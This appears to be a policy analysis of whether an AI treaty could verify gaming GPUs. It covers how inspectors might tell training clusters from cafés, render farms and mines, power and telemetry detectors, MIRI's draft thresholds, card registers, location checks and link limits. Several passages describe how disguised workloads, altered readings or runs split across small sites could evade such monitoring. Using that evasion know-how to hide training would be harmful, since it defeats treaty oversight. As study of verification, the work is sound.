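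Cloud gaming needs good connections to the players but little bandwidth between the servers, because each game runs separately. If a stream takes 50 megabits per second, 150 streams need 7.5 gigabits per second for the whole site. The Puro-2B cluster had 50 gigabits per second per card between its servers. An inspector who finds InfiniBand in a cloud-gaming hall should ask what it is for. Evasive answers about the cards are less telling, because an operator may be worried about NVIDIA's ban on gaming cards in data centers.

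### Render farms and former mines

Render farms produce images for films, advertising and design. Complex scenes have to fit in a card's memory, so high-memory cards such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 suit them. Before a deadline, a farm may run at full load for days, and it needs large shared storage for scenes and finished frames. In these respects it resembles a training cluster, but its cards exchange little data because each can usually work on its own frame. A farm should also have project files, client contracts and finished frames that account for the hours on its electricity bill.

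Cryptocurrency mines use power in a pattern even closer to that of training, with cards running day and night at an almost constant load, but their internal wiring is very different. Miners often connected each card to a cheap computer with little memory through a single PCIe lane, a sixteenth of a gaming card's normal link.

The age of the cards can help check a claim that they came from a cryptocurrency mine. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, a month before the RTX 4090 went on sale, so RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s can't be left over from mining ether. Some smaller currencies are still mined with GPUs, and an owner who mines them should have records of the payments. The building also deserves attention because a former mine has the power supply and cooling that a training cluster needs.

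### Rental firms, universities and distributors

A rental marketplace connects GPU owners with customers who need cards for a few hours or months, so the marketplace company may own no cards itself. Use varies with demand, and low use is as normal as high use, as Chinese data centers found in spring 2025. In December 2026, 钛媒体's *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了* reported that owners who rent out computing power were stuck with their investments after the price of a card fell 4,000 yuan in two weeks.

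Universities train models openly, so signs of training there are expected. The two Tsinghua clusters had 64 and 96 cards, far fewer than a thousand. An inspector can compare how such clusters are used with grants, publications and lists of users.

Distributors hold the most cards with the least activity, since boxed cards draw no power. At the sales rate estimated earlier for the RTX 5090, NVIDIA's partners sell 2,000 to 3,300 a day worldwide, so a thousand cards in a large distributor's warehouse would be ordinary stock. Tracking cards after the sale is harder. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that a vendor cannot see whether a shipped GPU is used as declared. Prosecutors in a server-smuggling case have alleged false paperwork about buyers, so inspectors should confirm a sale with the buyer and match serial numbers at the destination.

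### Which signs are useful

The table compares what an inspector would normally expect to find. Individual sites will differ.

| Holder | Load over a day | Traffic between servers | Shared storage | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | steady for days or weeks | heavy | text and saved models | few users, long jobs |
| Internet café | follows customers | mostly loading games | game library | many short paid sessions |
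| Cloud gaming | peaks with players | very little | game library | player accounts |
| Render farm | heavy before deadlines | mostly scenes and frames | very large | clients and finished images |
| Cryptocurrency mine | steady | almost none | almost none | mining payments |
| Rental firm | varies | depends on customers | varies | customers and card-hours |

Steady load distinguishes training from most gaming, but not from mining or rendering. Shared storage is weaker evidence of training because many Chinese internet cafés use diskless PCs that load games from a central server. Training data also doesn't necessarily need more space than games. At 2 to 4 bytes per token, the 1.4 trillion tokens used for Puro-2B would take only 3 to 6 terabytes, no more than a well-stocked game library.

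Fast links between servers are the best visible sign of pooling for large-model training, because gaming, mining and most rendering do not need them. However, rental firms and universities may have them for lawful training, and a business without them could still belong to a pool that trains over the internet. Steady network traffic like that of a Pluralis-8B contributor would be unusual for a café PC but easy to overlook in a server room.

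### Measuring the work directly

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably distinguish training a model from running one or from work unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought this would be difficult to do using power draw alone if a state was trying to hide the work. Later experiments are more encouraging.

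Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including the RTX 5080 and RTX 5090. Once a second, they collected nine readings that NVIDIA cards already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The other work included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining and 36 of rendering or video processing. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

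The named test categories did not include video games, the most common use of gaming GPUs. The software also wrongly flagged about 3% of samples of other work as training. At that rate, a single check of a 107-computer café would flag about three computers even if nobody was training. Longer measurements should help, but only if the owner has not altered the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents such changes, but an inspector cannot count on gaming cards already sold to have it.

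A sensor outside the card avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in a GPU's power cables ten million times a second. They distinguished training from running models and from 25 other workloads with 97% accuracy, and found the weight update particularly easy to recognize. But inspectors would need access to each card they wanted to test.

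One meter on a building's power supply would be simpler. Cards in a training cluster calculate together and then exchange data together, so their power use rises and falls in step. Players start and stop at different times, which should smooth out the total. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3% of power capacity unused at its peaks, compared with 21% for running models.

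In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings and gave false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The most effective disguise they tested escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in small-scale tests it required 93% more computation.

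The method would need changes for gaming clusters because it searches for power cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while the Puro-2B cluster's cycles lasted 4.1 to 12.9 seconds. Longer recordings would allow a search for slower cycles, but other equipment's power use may vary at the same pace. Kimpson and colleagues warn that loops in ordinary software, batches of AI requests and a GPU's power controls can produce a training-like rhythm. A detection is therefore a reason to inspect the computers but doesn't prove that they are training a model.

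### A rental marketplace where customers fine-tune models

When training is part of the business, an inspector has to find out how much training each customer does, not just whether any training occurs. Kimpson and colleagues note that their detector would also flag permitted fine-tuning.

Ordinary customer jobs usually need far less computing than large-model training. Fine-tuning took half an hour on one RTX 4090 in Schultheis and Alistarh's test, while a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.4 million card-hours on RTX 5090s at Puro-2B's speed. A customer who rented eight RTX 5090s for a week would use about a thousandth of that. Sorting customers by card-hours would therefore identify the few who should be questioned.

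Customers could still divide a large run among several accounts or companies, so inspectors would have to combine records from different marketplaces and look for rentals with the same payer, the same building or steady traffic between them. A shared building is a particularly useful sign, because ordinary training needs hundreds of cards on one fast network, which few hosts are likely to offer. A member of an internet pool could rent just one card, but that card would send and receive data throughout the job, whereas ordinary fine-tuning mostly moves data at the start and end.

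The number of card-hours a customer uses may become a less reliable guide to how much the customer gains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that more powerful fine-tuning could make the boundary between training and running models less useful for regulation. A customer who starts from a strong open model can gain a lot from few card-hours.

### A cloud-gaming hall that runs AI jobs at night

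A cloud-gaming company has idle GPUs while its players sleep and a good commercial reason to rent them out. A daytime visitor would see a real gaming business that accounts for every card, but would not learn how the cards are used at night.

The number of cards limits what the hall could train. If 150 RTX 5090s were free for eight hours a night, then at that cluster's speed they could match the computation used to train Puro-2B in about 20 nights, but 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than three years. A hall with 1,000 cards would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could use this calculation to focus on large halls.

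Monitoring a large hall would require recordings that cover whole nights. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) argues for continuous measurement because undeclared training can start and stop within a period of declared work. Its 62 test runs total 23.4 hours, and some use cards that split their time between training and running a model. All the AI tests used a small model with 168 million weights, so they are only a first step toward monitoring a full hall.

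Limits on a site's network may be easier to check than what its GPUs compute. Scher and Thiergart favor a limit on outside traffic, like the one BIS asked about in 2023, because a group of chips could still be used to answer users' questions under it. In a gaming hall, slow links between servers would hardly affect games or AI jobs that fit on one server. The outside connection is harder to restrict because an average site needs nearly 1 GB/s for its streams, which is enough for training methods such as DiLoCo.

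## Whether a treaty can verify gaming GPUs chip by chip

Once inspectors know about a hall full of gaming GPUs, they have a fair chance of working out what it does. A treaty also needs some assurance about halls that nobody has reported. The argument that gaming GPUs make this assurance impossible has four premises:

1. Gaming GPUs can train models that a treaty would restrict.
2. Enough of these cards exist outside any register.
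3. A state could gather the cards it needs without other states noticing.
4. Registering or inspecting every card would cost more than states and their citizens would accept.

All four have to hold for a training run of the same size, which is difficult because larger runs produce models that matter more but use more cards, which are harder to hide. The argument succeeds only if some run is large enough to matter and small enough to conceal.

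### How verification proposals treat gaming GPUs

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements leave out gaming GPUs. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips keep logs for inspectors to check, but only "ML chips", specialized processors with fast links. Shavit names the RTX 4090 as an example of a chip the system excludes, and calls policing people's use of their own computers ethically unacceptable. He accepts that, as a result, the unmonitored computing power sets a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors can reliably detect.

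Scher and Thiergart would use the definition of an AI chip from US export controls, which excludes most GPUs not meant for data centers. They warn that if people could pool gaming GPUs effectively for distributed training, this would cause "major problems" for verification, and that fixing those problems could harm privacy.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their analysis to thousands of high-end chips working for months. They explain that a much lower threshold would intrude on consumer hardware, because 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s. To verify how anyone uses a few tens of H100s, inspectors would also have to verify that nobody has assembled 100 gaming cards. The ratio is based on speeds in INT8, an 8-bit integer format. In 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit sums, which suits training, 100 RTX 4090s equal about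 17 H100s.

The most recent of these studies, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), also excludes consumer GPUs and leaves to others the question of whether they could be used to break an agreement. It does list training on consumer GPUs among the trends that will make any threshold harder to maintain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that works differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Owners would have to place any group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. The draft's definition of an AI chip can include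 hardware designed for other purposes if it can be effectively repurposed. An owner with enough gaming GPUs would therefore be covered, but a player with one RTX 5090 (0.42 H100-equivalents) would not.

### Sixteen H100s, counted in gaming cards

The number of gaming cards that fit under the limit depends on which of their two peak speeds counts. The table gives the largest number that an owner could keep in one place without registering them. Its last row applies a memory limit that MIRI added in April 2026.

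| Limit | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 converted to 48 GB | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents, 16-bit sums | 47 | 47 | 37 | 31 |
| 16 H100-equivalents, 32-bit sums | 95 | 95 | 75 | 31 |
| 1,280 GB of memory | 53 | 26 | 40 | 13 |

The draft points to the first row, because it calculates total processing performance in the same way as the US export rules.

This makes the limit stricter for gaming cards than for H100s. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s because, at 50% utilization in FP8, that many would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the speed of Puro-2B's first phase, 37 RTX 5090s would take 13 days and 3.6 years to reach the same totals. Counting the cards by their 32-bit performance would allow 75 of them, which would take about as long as the H100s.

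Both published gaming clusters would have needed registration under the rule, though Puro-2B's would not have needed it at the start of its run. That run began on 24 cards, equivalent to about 10 H100s, and finished on 96, equivalent to 41. The 64 RTX 4090s that ran MEPipe were equivalent to 21. The complete Puro-2B run, at 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, would also have required advance approval.

### The memory limit of April 2026

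MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the amendment. A review and simulations suggested that someone could evade the original limit by spreading a training run over many small sites, each below the threshold. The new definition therefore also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The wording leaves unclear whether a gaming GPU's memory counts toward the total. The explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a type of stacked memory that data-center chips use and gaming GPUs lack, so on that reading a gaming card adds nothing. The definition itself refers to "accelerator memory", which would include the memory of any GPU that counts as an AI chip. The definition would presumably prevail in a dispute, but a treaty should settle the question in its text.

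If gaming memory counts, the amendment changes little for ordinary RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, because the limit on computing power applies first. It matters much more for cards with extra memory. An owner could keep 26 converted RTX 4090s instead of 47, or 13 RTX PRO 6000s instead of 31.

The limit would also cover businesses that have nothing to do with AI, because the draft treats chips in the same place as one cluster, whether or not fast links connect them. The average Chinese internet café has 107 computers. If each had a 12 GB card, the café would have 1,284 GB of memory, 4 GB over the limit. With RTX 4070s, its computing power would be only about 13 H100-equivalents.

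China has 93,100 such cafés, and if only a tenth exceeded the threshold, inspectors would have more than 9,000 sites to visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the world's nuclear facilities, carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). At that pace, visiting each site once would take more than three years. The drafters could avoid this by counting only cards with at least 24 GB of memory, since smaller cards are of little use for training large models.

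### What gaming GPUs could train

The first premise holds for small models. Puro-2B shows that gaming cards can complete a training run above the draft's monitoring threshold. But that run used about a sixtieth of the computation at which the draft's ban begins, and Scher and colleagues judge that models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

Nobody has published a training run of close to 10²⁴ FLOP on gaming cards. At 20 training tokens per weight, such a run would produce a model with about 91 billion weights, roughly 45 times as many as Puro-2B. The cards have enough computing power, but the engineering is untested at that scale.

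A defender of the argument can reply that an amount of computation that is harmless today will not stay harmless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, in less than four years a training run the size of Puro-2B's would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor such computers and add that it would not be "morally desirable" to try.

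Their answer is to restrict the research that produces better methods. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. In their plan, this restriction keeps gaming GPUs out of the treaty's reach. A treaty that tracked chips but left research free would have to keep lowering its limits until they covered GPUs in people's homes.

The cheater may also not need to train a model from scratch. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Their draft therefore bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. An unregistered group of 37 RTX 5090s could reach that limit in a little over four months, if the model fits in memory. But 16 H100s could reach it in about ten weeks, so this weakness comes from the size of the limit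 and would remain without gaming GPUs.

### Cards outside any register

The second premise is the easiest to accept. By the high estimate, people own about 6.8 million gaming cards with 24 GB or more of memory, and even a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 1 to 3% of them.

One objection is that unregistered data-center chips may be just as plentiful as gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which it could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s on average, they would nearly match the computing power of all the high-memory gaming cards, and they would have far better memory and links. A weaker objection is that gaming cards are in other people's computers, so a cheater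 would have to buy them. That only moves the difficulty to the third premise.

A state that already had hidden data-center chips would have little reason to use RTX 5090s. Gaming GPUs would widen a verification gap that a treaty would have from its first day anyway.

Ten years into a treaty, gaming GPUs could be the largest source of unregistered computing power. If inspectors tracked every new data-center chip from the factory, hidden data-center chips would age and fail without replacement, while shops went on selling new gaming cards. Scher and colleagues suggest identifying AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix-multiplication units, and starting with the few companies that make this memory. Gaming GPUs have the units but not the memory, so a check that relied on memory makers would miss them.

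### Gathering the cards unnoticed

The third premise depends most on the size of the run. The table extends the earlier card counts for a 100-day run and adds the electricity the cards would draw at their rated power, excluding the rest of the servers and the cooling.

| Training run | RTX 5090s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 600–1,900 | 0.35–1.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,000–19,000 | 3.5–11 MW |
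| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60,000–190,000 | 35–110 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 600,000–1.9 million | 350–1,100 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A 1-megawatt site uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 0.1-megawatt site fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. In one test they cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The evidence comes from a single open study of sites that nobody was trying to hide, so the true limit could be higher or lower.

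By that standard, satellites would probably miss a gaming cluster big enough for 10²⁴ FLOP and might miss one big enough for 10²⁵. They would have a good chance of finding one built for 10²⁶. Shop prices would give little warning of purchases below about 20,000 cards in a quarter.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, as they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to detect any attempt to gather a large number of consumer GPUs. Two cases in China offer some support for this. Journalists learned of the factory that converted 4,000 gaming cards in a month, and the plan for 12,000 RTX 4090s in Urumqi appeared in a public tender. Those 12,000 cards would have amounted to about 4,000 H100-equivalents, or 250 times the registration limit in MIRI's draft.

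These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody involved was hiding from treaty inspectors. They still suggest that a project with thousands of cards involves too many suppliers and workers to stay entirely secret. The third premise is therefore plausible at 10²⁴ FLOP, doubtful at 10²⁵ and weak above that.

A pool of GPUs connected over the internet would not need a building. The contributors to Pluralis-8B had one GPU each, so none would have had to register under MIRI's draft, although the draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But a pool open to the public cannot be secret, and a pool of a state's own sites needs staff at each one.

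### What a register of every card would cost

The fourth premise combines two costs that differ greatly. Inspections could be cheap, because inspectors need to look at only a sample of cards. Baker gives a formula for the number to examine each year:

F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

N is the number of cards on the register, M is the number needed for a violation, p is the desired chance of catching at least one of those M cards, and F is the number of inspection rounds a year.

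Suppose a register listed all 6.8 million high-memory gaming cards and inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching a 100-day run. They would need to inspect a sample of the cards every 100 days. To catch a run that used 600 cards, they would have to examine about 26,000 cards each time, or 95,000 a year. For a run that used 60,000 cards, 950 a year would be enough. Even the larger number is comparable to the IAEA's workload, which Baker estimates at about 140,000 inventory items examined a year, in addition to 25,000 seals checked.

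A register of gaming cards would be hard to keep accurate. The items the IAEA checks are in about 700 facilities whose operators keep accounts of them, whereas gaming cards are in millions of homes, and people sell them, break them and move house without telling anyone. If 5% of the entries were out of date, a round of 26,000 checks would find about 1,300 cards missing for innocent reasons and, on average, only two or three missing because they were in the secret cluster. Inspectors would have to follow up every case to find those two or three.

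Registration would be harder to enforce for graphics cards than for cars, although cars are far more numerous and governments already register them. A car needs a number plate to use public roads, so police can spot an unregistered one, but a graphics card works equally well without registration. The cards in a secret cluster would also be the least likely to be registered, and inspecting a sample drawn from the register can't find unregistered cards.

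Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections is favorable only because he assumes that the rules cover data centers and that ordinary chips offer no loophole. The fourth premise is therefore sound as a claim about registering every chip. But it supports the argument less than it appears to, because a treaty can follow MIRI's draft and register only large collections. The remaining problem is finding large collections that their owners have not declared.

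### Location checks and sales records

Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip helps prove where it is. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel at a limited speed, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which stops another computer from answering in its place. Scher and Thiergart think the method could be ready in two to four years.

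Such a mechanism would not help with gaming cards already in use, which lack it. The Puro-2B group got past NVIDIA's driver restrictions, so a determined owner could also get past a check added by a software update. Scher and colleagues make the same point about data-center chips, whose owners could decline to update them.

New cards could carry a better-protected location check, but it would be too rough to tell 600 cards in one building from 600 cards in bedrooms across a city. It could show that a card sold in California is now in China, which would help enforce export rules. The card also has to be online, as most gaming PCs are, but a secret cluster need not be. A treaty could treat cards that stop reporting as suspicious, but this would also flag many that are broken or in storage.

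American lawmakers have focused on exports. The Chip Security Act, as introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location checks on export-controlled chips before they leave the country. Such a law would affect the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 only when they are exported, and it would not add location checks to the millions already sold.

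Sales records would work sooner. MIRI's draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, a threshold that three RTX 4090s or three RTX 5090s just exceed. Most gamers would never attract attention. Distributors' records would be more useful than shops', because a buyer who needs thousands of cards will probably go to a wholesaler. Serial numbers on each invoice would also let inspectors trace a card found in an undeclared cluster.

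### Limits on links

Inspectors could also impose the kind of traffic limit that Scher and Thiergart favor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested one in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while answering text requests took about 10 KB/s and generating images peaked at about 700 KB/s. They propose a limit of 1 MB/s and report that it also worked against DiLoCo, the method that synchronizes only once in hundreds of cycles.

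The test was small, and the monitoring software ran on the owner's machines, so an owner who altered it could send false readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the prototype lacks realism. Loading a model onto the servers also briefly broke the limit.

The bigger problem for gaming GPUs is that games need more traffic than text models do. A cloud-gaming stream of 50 megabits per second uses six times the proposed limit, and a 100 GB game would take 28 hours to download. Many internet cafés load every game from a central server, so they would have to close under the limit. The limit could suit a rental firm that declares a cluster of gaming cards for running models, or a cloud-gaming hall that limits only the links between its game servers, but it offers nothing for cards in homes.

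### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

People are the best source of information about an unregistered site. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, with precedents in other fields, but note that their results depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Larger clusters therefore favor inspectors, because more people are involved. A cluster of 60,000 cards fills 7,500 eight-card servers and needs electricians, suppliers and maintenance staff, while a small, trusted team could run the 75 servers needed for 600 cards.

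To act on tips, MIRI relies on challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that a state suspects, whether or not its owner has declared it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them, but no member had requested one by 2021, according to a source that Baker and colleagues cite. States may hesitate to accuse each other on weak evidence, and evidence about a warehouse of gaming cards would often be weak because many businesses hold them lawfully.

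Without such a right, the IAEA's early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Baker recounts that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting. After the discovery in 1991, the agency gained broader powers to look for secret sites. A chip treaty that allowed inspections only of declared clusters would start with the same weakness, and gaming GPUs would make it easier to exploit because buying them is legal and common.

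### Raising the thresholds

Negotiators could also accept the gap and set a treaty's limits high enough that gaming GPUs do not matter. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals, two of which, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. *A Narrow Path* starts to regulate computing power at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and *Keep the Future Human* at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 240 and 2,400 RTX 5090s at the higher 16-bit peak.

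Under those rules, the argument about gaming GPUs largely fails. An unregistered cluster of 240 cards, running at the per-card speed Puro-2B's training reached on 96 cards, would need almost 700 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would take at least 600,000 cards and 350 megawatts, which no state could plausibly hide. Internet cafés would also not have to register.

Raising the threshold would make much stronger models legal. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model, and they prefer to stop too early. A government that shares their fears therefore cannot solve the gaming-GPU problem with a higher threshold. A government that worries only about the very largest models can ignore gaming GPUs for now, but it would have to reconsider as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a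 model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take only about 10²⁴ in a little over six years.
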